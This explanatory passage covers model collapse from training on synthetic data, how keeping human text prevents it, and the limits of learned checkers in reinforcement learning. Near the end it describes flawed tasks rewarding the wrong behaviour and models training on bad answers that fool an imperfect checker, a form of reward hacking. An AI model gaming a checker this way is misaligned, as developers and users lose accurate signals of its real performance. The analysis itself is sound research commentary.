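In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported that models can deteriorate when each generation trains on the previous one's output, a problem known as model collapse. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) describes it as a gradual loss of information about the real data. Rare things are especially vulnerable. Suppose a word makes up one in every 1,000 words of human text, and a model that has learned this perfectly writes 1,000 words for its successor. The chance that the word never appears is

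0.999^1000 = 37%

If it doesn't appear, the successor can't learn it, and neither can later generations. Real training sets are far larger, but they also contain far rarer facts and expressions.

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that collapse no longer occurred when each generation trained on the original real data plus all the synthetic data so far. In the example, the missing word would still be in the human text. Regularly adding new human text also prevents collapse, according to research summarised in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025).

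The two findings are compatible because they describe different ways of training. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls collapse inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, but developers have little reason to do that, since they can keep their old collections of human text. A more realistic risk is that unlabelled AI text makes new web pages less useful for training. The reply to Shumailov and colleagues shows that synthetic text need not do harm, but not that a trillion synthetic tokens can replace a trillion new human ones.

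Synthetic data can add something new when a program checks it. Reasoning training works this way, and the *International AI Safety Report* describes models trained on millions of chains of reasoning they had generated themselves. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned board games by playing against itself, and the rules determined who had won.

### Practice tasks and the need for a checker

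Reinforcement learning requires suitable tasks instead of more text. With the usual method, a model learns little from problems it always solves or always fails, so developers need harder problems as their models improve. A program can generate endless sums or puzzles, but realistic tasks are much harder to make. Tasks with faults like those in SWE-bench Pro would reward the wrong behaviour in training. OpenAI's agents still usually fail when they try to create training or evaluation environments without help.

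A shortage of human text is unlikely to be the main limit in mathematics and much of programming, because models can produce new solutions and programs can check them. Data remain a more serious limit for knowledge that people have rarely written down, and for work that needs judgment, such as choosing a research question or advising a client. Models can generate many attempts at such work, but it is hard to tell which are good.

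The *International AI Safety Report* describes research on training separate models to check answers in these fields. The checkers' mistakes would matter most on difficult tasks, where good answers are rare. If a model made a million attempts and nearly all were bad, a checker that accepted every good answer but also 5% of bad ones would accept nearly 50,000 bad answers.

| Model's success rate | Good answers accepted | Bad answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are bad |
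|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200,000 | 40,000 | 17% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 49,500 | 83% |

On the harder task, the model would train mostly on bad answers that had fooled the checker. Human experts might make fewer mistakes, but at half an hour per answer, a million answers would take them 500,000 hours.
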